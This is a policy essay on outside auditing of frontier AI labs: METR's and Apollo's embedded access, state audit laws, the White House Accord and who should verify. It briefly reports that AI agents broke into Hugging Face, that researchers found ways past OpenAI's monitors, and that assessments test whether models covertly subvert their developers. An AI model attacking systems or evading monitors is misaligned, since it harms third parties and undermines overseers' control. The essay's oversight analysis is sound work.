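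The access changed the estimate slightly. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's comparable figure was 1.9 because it included the unreleased models. That difference is well within the margin of error. More important, METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, a comparison nobody could have made without such access. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

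Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions from METR's 5 November report. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

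His second reason is serious, because publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger under study. But a second group of cleared experts could still examine the same evidence in private, which would let the public rely on more than one organisation's judgement.

### The promises of September

On 12 September, while METR was working on that assessment, Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". According to Reuters, both companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared that the reports would reveal trade secrets.

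Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

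METR is the only evaluator with these rights so far. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level study a narrow question and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can dispute. Those at the highest level also get access close to an employee's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

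Even the highest level has practical limits. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could not audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. METR cannot easily send more people because it has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

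Google has no publicly known programme of this kind, but it took part in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, and the companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose in the public report. METR designed the exercise to assess companies instead of single models and to be repeatable at intervals, so it resembles Ball's proposal more than most later arrangements do. But it did not place assessors inside Google for months, whereas Anthropic has since agreed to host assessors for that long.

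### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcements at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

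The table compares the four agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic. Misaligned behaviour means behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, and a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Assessor | Question | Duration and staff | Models and data | Employees | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Duration unclear; six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see; no customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
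| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning; a second study of its monitors, agreed in outline | Unclear | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records for that run | Unclear | Reports to follow; terms unclear |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months; six people | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Authorised staff chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
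| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests after the main stage of training | Unclear | Models and safety documents approved by OpenAI | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Reports to follow; terms unclear |
| Goodfire | How to monitor training, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

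Apollo's agreement has the most detailed public terms. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that models do not do so under demanding tests, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only particular models and periods. OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

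The terms restrict what Apollo can publish from interviews. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that her team had run agents for a week with the monitor switched off, Apollo could publish this only with formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence. If OpenAI refused to confirm it and Apollo found no other evidence, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not tell readers that the monitor had been off.

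METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but for now only on one training run. In October it had proposed a much broader alignment assessment to establish the worst that a developer's agents could plausibly do. Under that proposal, outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's tools for simulating tasks. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive", as Mother Jones noted.

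Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers improve their models, so its work is closer to technical support than to an assessment. This help may do more for safety than a public report would, but it gives outsiders less to check.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without prior approval, which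 is likely to discourage someone who wants to report a problem discreetly.

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to act without a legal duty, but concluded that the agreements did not fulfil Altman's September pledge. He noticed that OpenAI had presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning the pledge. He hoped that this first phase would lead to wider access.

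OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments. It expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

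OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman promised, and the fear of leaks explains this better than the lack of an accepted standard does. OpenAI is right that no such standard exists, but by 16 November it could have used METR's October proposals or Anthropic's published terms as a model. METR now works inside both companies, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping its training methods from Anthropic. Stricter rules about what assessors may take away would address the fear of leaks and still let them talk to an engineer. Anthropic's arrangement may prove less generous in practice than it looks, since METR has yet to publish a full assessment under the new terms.

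### How often companies respond in public

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines what companies do after outsiders report a danger. Stephen Casper and three colleagues extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

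The researchers classified 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might reveal a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the outside finding.

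The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments did not make up for this. The researchers could document some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

These figures measure public accountability better than they measure safety. If a company quietly repaired a flaw, or announced the repair without crediting the outsiders, the researchers would have counted no response. For example, if OpenAI had told only METR and Redwood about the repairs to its monitoring system, and neither had mentioned them publicly, the public record would contain a serious finding and no response. A company may also have already known about a problem, or have replaced the model before the report came out.

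The study may also overcount repairs, because a company can announce a new safeguard and credit the evaluator even if the safeguard does not work. Public documents rarely show whether anyone tested it afterwards. The true share of findings that led to an effective repair could therefore be well above 14% or below it. The study ends in August, too early to cover anything that Anthropic or OpenAI has done under the autumn agreements.

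The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for access, company responses, repairs, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. Requiring companies to reply to each serious finding would also improve the evidence, because a missing reply would then show that the company had broken a rule.

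### Assessments without a standard

The outside assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic weaken the claim that frontier developers cannot safely let outsiders in. Both companies gave competent researchers access to internal records that the public will never see, and the researchers found vulnerabilities and misleading statements that the companies had missed or left uncorrected. It remains unclear whether outsiders can see enough to clear a company of a suspicion. In each case the company had chosen the assessor and agreed to the questions, and it kept some control over the evidence.

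None of these assessments compared a company's conduct with a requirement that someone else had set. The Hugging Face team explained what the agents had done, but did not judge whether OpenAI had taken the precautions a careful developer should take. The researchers who tested the monitors found ways past them, but no rule specifies how many actions a monitor is allowed to miss. Even METR, whose access at Anthropic probably comes closest to AVERI's second assurance level, has no pass mark to apply.

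Apollo's assessment will look most like an audit because it starts from four stated claims. But if Apollo finds two ambiguous cases among a million internal runs, the published terms don't specify whether the claim that models "have not attempted subversion" would then be false. They also don't specify how strong the evidence for that claim has to be. Apollo will have to decide both questions itself, and another assessor could reasonably decide differently.

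Anthropic's policy on AI research is a case where a standard would make a difference. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra, who wrote after reading her colleagues' report that the company appeared to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. This was her own reading of the policy, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 leaves room for disagreement. An auditor would have had to settle which measure of progress the policy refers to and report whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Instead, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

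## What the laws, the bills and the White House accord require

METR and the other assessors work inside OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' agreement. From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but a developer that does badly in the audit will still be able to release its next model. Among those who favour audits, Fathom would keep participation voluntary, Hadfield would make it compulsory for catastrophic risks, and Ball leaves open whether a developer without a certificate could keep operating.

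### The audit that Illinois will require

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. The act requires third-party safety audits of "large frontier developers", meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic are both large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

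Under the revenue test, a well-funded lab that sold almost nothing and used its best model for its own research would avoid the audit, unless a larger company controlled it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in research spending would cover that lab.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The auditor checks compliance with this part of the act, including whether the framework covers the ten topics and whether the developer does what it promised. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the thresholds are strict enough. A developer that makes an important change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. This law would still have let Anthropic drop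 its pledge to pause, because the company published its reasons.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk narrows the audit further. It covers only risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack by an AI agent left to run on its own would meet that condition, but an attack on a hospital in which criminals directed a model step by step would not, even if many patients died. Yet much of officials' concern about Mythos Preview was that it could help human hackers.

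The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can insist that they be read on its premises, and can restrict copying and even note-taking. An auditor who could not take notes would struggle to check 30,000 agent runs. The act does not mention interviews with staff, which Chiodo considers the most important evidence, or the right to run a model. An auditor might argue that both are necessary, but would have to persuade the developer, which is also its client.

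Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has settled them for frontier AI yet. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the law assumes.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it must also send to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. These officials can request access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Another clause exempts unredacted reports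 held by the officials from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected them to hold some, but no clause requires the developer to provide one.

The attorney general can sue a large developer that skips the audit, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework, but a bad report is not in itself an offence. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The smallest company the audit covers takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the highest first penalty would be less than a day's revenue. The act does not explain how to count violations, so the total could grow if a court counted each skipped test separately.

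One clause of the Illinois act resembles a licence. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. But the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act does not let the agency reject it because a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

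### Disclosure in New York and auditors in California

New York's governor signed the first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its definitions and maximum penalties match those in Illinois. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

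The New York act does not require an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) states that the Illinois audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law". When a large developer releases a model in New York, it must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing the risks, but it could apparently comply by reporting that none did. The Illinois and New York acts both forbid large developers to break their own frameworks, but in New York no outsider has to check for violations, so officials would depend on employees, incident reports and the company's own admissions to learn of them.

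California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a similar disclosure law. In September 2026 the state added two laws about auditors, but neither requires developers to hire them.

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 what an auditor must show to become an official independent verification organization. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers do not have to use such an organization before developing or deploying a model, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The final law covers only audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, while an earlier version that the California State Assembly analysed also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard".

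SB 813 also lost the liability shield that an earlier version offered developers. In a lawsuit over harm, a court may now treat the fact that a developer was audited as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The hospital in the earlier example could therefore still win against an audited company. But developers have little reason to pay for a voluntary audit that protects them so little. Most of the demand may come from Illinois, if developers that need an auditor there prefer one approved by California.

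AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must meet rules on independence, and the public can report their misconduct to the agency.

| | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
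|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers; audit only above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Auditors that want state designation | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit |
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year | No, disclosure only | No | No |
| What the auditor checks | The act's requirements and the developer's own framework | No audit | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The act regulates the auditor's conduct |
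| Who may audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer; no state licence | No audit | Voluntary state designation | Registered auditors only |
| Starting date | Audit and framework: 1 January 2028; filing with the state: 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Ban on unregistered auditors: 1 January 2029 |
| Who sees the results | The developer in full; officials and the public with redactions | Public: framework and reports on new models; state office: incidents and internal risks | Agency and legislature: yearly reports on the auditors' methods | The audited company |
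| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Loss of designation | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general |

Virginia has not gone as far. Its legislature asked a commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that helped with the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones.

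Audits under the Illinois act can begin a year before California bans unregistered auditors. Until that ban takes effect, a developer can choose any firm that meets the act's general conditions. If the firm is incompetent, the state may not notice until it reads the redacted report.

### The White House Accord

Six companies have promised to undergo outside audits even where no law requires them. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the accord.

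Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyber attacks and chemical or biological weapons, and will ensure the models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". An internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will then assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors will receive the reports and make sure the company deals with their findings.

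Under the phrase "operating as intended," auditors would again judge a company by its own intentions. If a company designed a monitor to catch half of all dangerous actions and it caught half, an auditor could report that it was working. The signatories also promise to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, which might eventually give auditors a firmer measure. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Joint standards also carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

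The Accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and quotes Trump's description of it as "morally binding". The Accord's text allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Until then, the pressure on companies to comply is indirect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers, is already investigating several AI developers. A signatory that falsely told customers it had completed an independent audit would give the FTC an obvious case. Emil Michael has also threatened new export controls against companies that do not "cooperate", but nobody has published what cooperation means, and he has not tied the threat to the Accord's audits.

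On 3 December the administration and the companies set deadlines. By the end of the month, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on board committees, saying they "will aim to" have a committee meet by the same date to review compliance with the Accord (CNA, 2026).

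Under this schedule, the companies have four weeks to hire their auditors, who start a month before the minimum standards are due. AVERI estimates that even a limited audit takes a few weeks to a few months. A board committee that meets in January may therefore review little more than the auditor's contract and plan. The dates still matter, because if these six companies keep their word, they will have outside auditors in 2027, a year before Illinois requires any.

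The administration's Super Intelligence Force will finish its own review at almost the same time, with a report due by about 1 February. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of its vice chairs, and according to Baker Botts the force is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies. Hindustan Times reports that Vice President JD Vance is a member and that David Sacks takes part from outside. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress. The force could answer part of her objection by recommending that the Accord's audits be made compulsory, but it would have to do so before they had produced much evidence.

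### A federal audit law and the states

Congress could make outside audits compulsory nationwide. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that grew out of the Great American AI Act draft, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. In late October, Crowell & Moring described the bill as still under consideration and said it contained many of the Accord's principles, including internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

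A federal audit law could displace the state laws if Congress chose to override them. If Congress left them in place, developers might face both a federal audit and an Illinois audit of the same conduct. The Illinois act therefore allows a developer to comply by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the federal text requires independent audits and incident reports at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. The state agency decides which federal texts qualify. A developer that chose this route and then failed the federal requirements would also violate the Illinois act, so the state's attorney general could still sue. New York's version of this clause covers only incident reports, because New York does not require audits.

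The Illinois clause also shows why the details of a federal bill matter more than whether it requires an "audit". A law modeled on the Accord, with an auditor who reports only to the company's board, would probably fail the Illinois test because it would keep the findings from the public. If Congress replaced the state laws with such a requirement, developers nationwide would have to be audited, but outsiders would learn less than they would have under the Illinois law.

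### One adverse finding

Suppose a developer has promised in its framework to test the final version of every model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. In the autumn of 2028, three weeks before the developer's newest model is due for release, the auditor discovers that the company tested only an earlier version.

In Illinois, the auditor's report would describe the lapse as a material deviation and include the developer's explanation and a recommendation. The auditor could still conclude that the developer had "substantially complied" overall. The developer would have 30 days to publish the summary and the redacted report, so it could release the model before publishing either. The act does not require the auditor to warn the state in the meantime, and the developer may have bound the auditor to confidentiality. The whistleblower section protects employees responsible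 for managing critical safety risks and does not mention auditors.

The developer would still have a strong reason to repeat the tests. It must publish a report summarising its risk assessments by the release date. If the summary implied that the developer had tested the final version, the attorney general could sue over a misleading statement as well as over the broken framework. If the summary was honest, customers and rivals would learn that the tests were out of date. Most developers would probably repeat tests that take only days rather than face either outcome. The law is much weaker if the tests take three months, or if the developer expects them to go badly.

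Under the Accord, the auditor's finding would go to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure that the company fixes the problem. The public might never hear of it. But a board can order managers to postpone a launch, which neither the Illinois attorney general nor the state's emergency agency can do under the act. In this example, the directors are the only people with clear power to stop the release in time. Whether they would use it depends on the company. At Meta, for instance, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who defied him.

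The FRONTIER Act would replace the auditor with a licensed verifier, which might be firmer about calling the lapse serious because it had to keep its licence. The publication deadline set by Congress would determine whether the public saw the finding before the release. Any delay to the release would depend on whether Congress gave someone the power to act on the finding.

### Whether a bad audit should stop a release

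The case for requiring audits is stronger than the case for stopping releases. From January 2027 New York will be able to punish large developers that break their frameworks, but its law provides no regular way to find out which ones have. Developers can refuse or end voluntary audits, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. Requiring audits would make the existing disclosure laws easier to enforce, even without a new penalty.

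Publicity, lawsuits and lost customers can then give developers some reason to fix problems. OpenAI repaired its monitoring system after METR and Redwood found ways past it, though no regulator had ordered it to. Corporate customers could refuse to buy from a developer with a poor audit. The Transparency Coalition draws a comparison with financial auditing, where a single scandal can destroy an auditor, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts. But Arthur Andersen's collapse did not save the investors who had relied on those accounts. Companies must also file audited accounts before they can sell shares to the American public, and the state AI laws have no equivalent requirement.

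California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an example of enforcement after the fact. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November 2026, four months after the agents broke into Hugging Face. ITPro quotes him as accusing OpenAI of an "internal culture" that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has tested these allegations yet. The case shows that a state can sue a frontier developer without an audit law, and a suit can force a company to produce records that it would not publish. But a suit like this one comes after the harm, and while Hugging Face could recover from the break-in, a court could not undo the release of a biological weapon.

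Liability also works less well as the possible harm grows. Suppose that postponing a release would cost a developer $100 million, and that going ahead carries a 1% chance of $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so the developer ought to wait. But if the company could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, its expected loss from lawsuits would be $50 million, which is less than the cost of waiting. Adding a $1 million penalty would not change the decision. The same problem arises with any harm larger than the company's assets, and those are the harms that the state laws call catastrophic. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount of the policy.

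This is the best argument for letting someone stop a release, and it applies to a small class of dangers. Tying that power to the present audits would also encourage developers to promise less. The auditor would measure each developer against its own framework, so a company that promised demanding tests and missed one could have its release blocked, while a company that had promised nothing, as Anthropic has promised nothing on cyber thresholds, would pass. The Illinois penalties may slightly encourage developers to promise less too, but a blocked release would cost far more than $1 million.

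A power to stop releases therefore needs a common standard to work fairly. The standard could begin with a few requirements that are easy to check, such as testing the final version of a model for biological and cyber dangers. If an auditor reported that a developer had skipped such a test, the attorney general could ask a court to hold the release until the developer had run it. Unlike OpenAI when it held back GPT-5.6, the developer would know in advance what could delay its launch and how to end the delay. Such a rule would not stop a developer that ran every test and released a dangerous model anyway. To prevent that, someone would have to decide how much danger is too much, which would be a licensing decision whether an official, a court or an auditor made it.

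Blocking a release would also do nothing about a model that causes harm before its release, like the one behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In such cases, an auditor's warning would have to stop the activity itself, for example by requiring the developer to suspend a group of agents until their monitor worked. An annual audit would rarely come in time, so such a rule would need auditors who were present all year and could report to someone other than the company that hired them.

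## Who should verify, who should pay and who checks the verifiers

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have until 31 December 2026 to engage an outside auditor, and each may pick its own. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses computer security and sells accredited AI audits. In an article for Fortune, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Without such rules, a firm could help design a company's safety controls, agree to examine only some of them, and then report that they work. Schellman would gain from a rule that reserved audits for accredited firms, but the Accord does leave these matters undefined.

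The verifier could be a government agency, a private organisation that the government approves, an accounting or security-certification firm, or a body that the industry sets up to regulate itself.

### Agencies, evaluators and accountants

Britain's AISI is the best evidence that a public body can attract people with the necessary skill. According to the think tank CEPA, it was the only organisation outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos to judge the model's safety, and it published an evaluation within a week. It hired some of its experts from American AI developers for what tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, calls a tour of duty in the British government.

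But AISI depends on the developers' cooperation. In November, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The MPs want the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

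A statute could guarantee an American agency access. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Amodei favours an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Its staff could read classified intelligence about who is trying to steal or misuse a model. But they would earn government salaries, and Hyperdimensional points out that existing statutes prevent agencies from being as fast and flexible as the job requires. Politics is the bigger problem. CAISI lost a director within days because he had worked for Anthropic, and officials later told it to stop publishing its assessments. Congress could give a new agency its own income and its leaders fixed terms, but these would not protect the agency much if the White House could still dismiss its leaders.

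Private evaluators such as METR have the most experience working inside frontier developers. They can pay staff more than a government agency can, and they do not answer to a minister. However, they would need security clearances to see classified material, and so far they have worked only inside companies that invited them. OpenAI, for instance, chose all four of its assessors.

Accounting firms and security certifiers know how to trace a decision through a company's records, and the largest have offices worldwide. They know less about how a model might evade a monitor. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has started working with AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, to combine the two skills. They offer a standard examination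 of a company's data-security controls together with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

Foreign governments will also decide whose findings to trust, and CEPA observes that they do not want to rely on the companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. That counts against having a US agency run secret tests. Australia plans to have its own regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposal that would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation of their models. The regulator would enforce the rules, and Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. Ball hopes foreign governments would accept a private verifier's audits.

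### The industry's own authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under government supervision and is funded by the industry. Hassabis wants independent technical experts to hold a majority on the new body's board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, so a private organisation would be licensing models one at a time.

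Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since worked on a version of this idea, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The labs had first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the joint work in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, but most details come from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information. A Chinese-language summary, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), gives a launch date of late 2026 or early 2027. It adds that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang objected, and officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

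SAFA's planners have not decided whether it should test models itself, but they want it to write rules for reporting incidents and to decide who is qualified to audit a developer. That last power would give the audited companies influence over who may audit them. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, appeared on a list of possible scientific advisers, though the planners had not approached everyone on it. If she took the post and stayed at METR, she would be advising the body that would decide whether METR may work as an auditor.

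Competitors have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside SAFA's first assessments, but if their models became capable enough, they might later have to follow standards they had no part in writing. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption.

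The best argument for such a body is that it could raise enough money to do the work well. Hassabis wrote that it would need substantial funds, mostly from industry, to hire excellent staff and buy computing power for large tests. Industry can fund a regulator without controlling it. FINRA's income comes from the firms it supervises, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can reject its rules. The reported plan for SAFA had not settled who could join, and no law obliges anyone to do so, so a developer that disliked a finding might leave and stop paying.

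Elon Musk has suggested that rival labs test each other's models before release. The labs have the skill and a strong incentive to look hard for faults. They also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, and a tester could learn how a competitor's product works.

The table compares the four candidates as they stand in late 2026.

| | Government agency | Approved private verifiers | Accounting and certification firms | Industry body |
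|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Strong at AISI; doubtful in the US | Strong, but few people | Strong on records, weaker on models | Could be strong if labs pay for it |
| Pay and speed | Low pay, slow purchasing | Higher pay, quick | High pay, many staff | High pay, quick |
| Classified knowledge | Yes | Only with clearances | Only with clearances | Only if the government shares it |
| Independence from the company | Good, though staff may return to labs | Depends on who chooses and pays | Weak if the client also buys advice | Weak unless outsiders control it |
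| Independence from politicians | Weak in the US at present | Better, unless officials threaten their approval | Fairly good | Depends on the government's role |
| Acceptance abroad | Poor for secret US tests | Possible | Best existing networks | Doubtful among excluded rivals |

A public body could approve the verifiers, assign them to developers and check their work, while evaluators and accountants examined each developer together. If the law required publication, this division would keep officials from choosing which findings to publish, but it would not settle who pays.

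### What happens when the client pays

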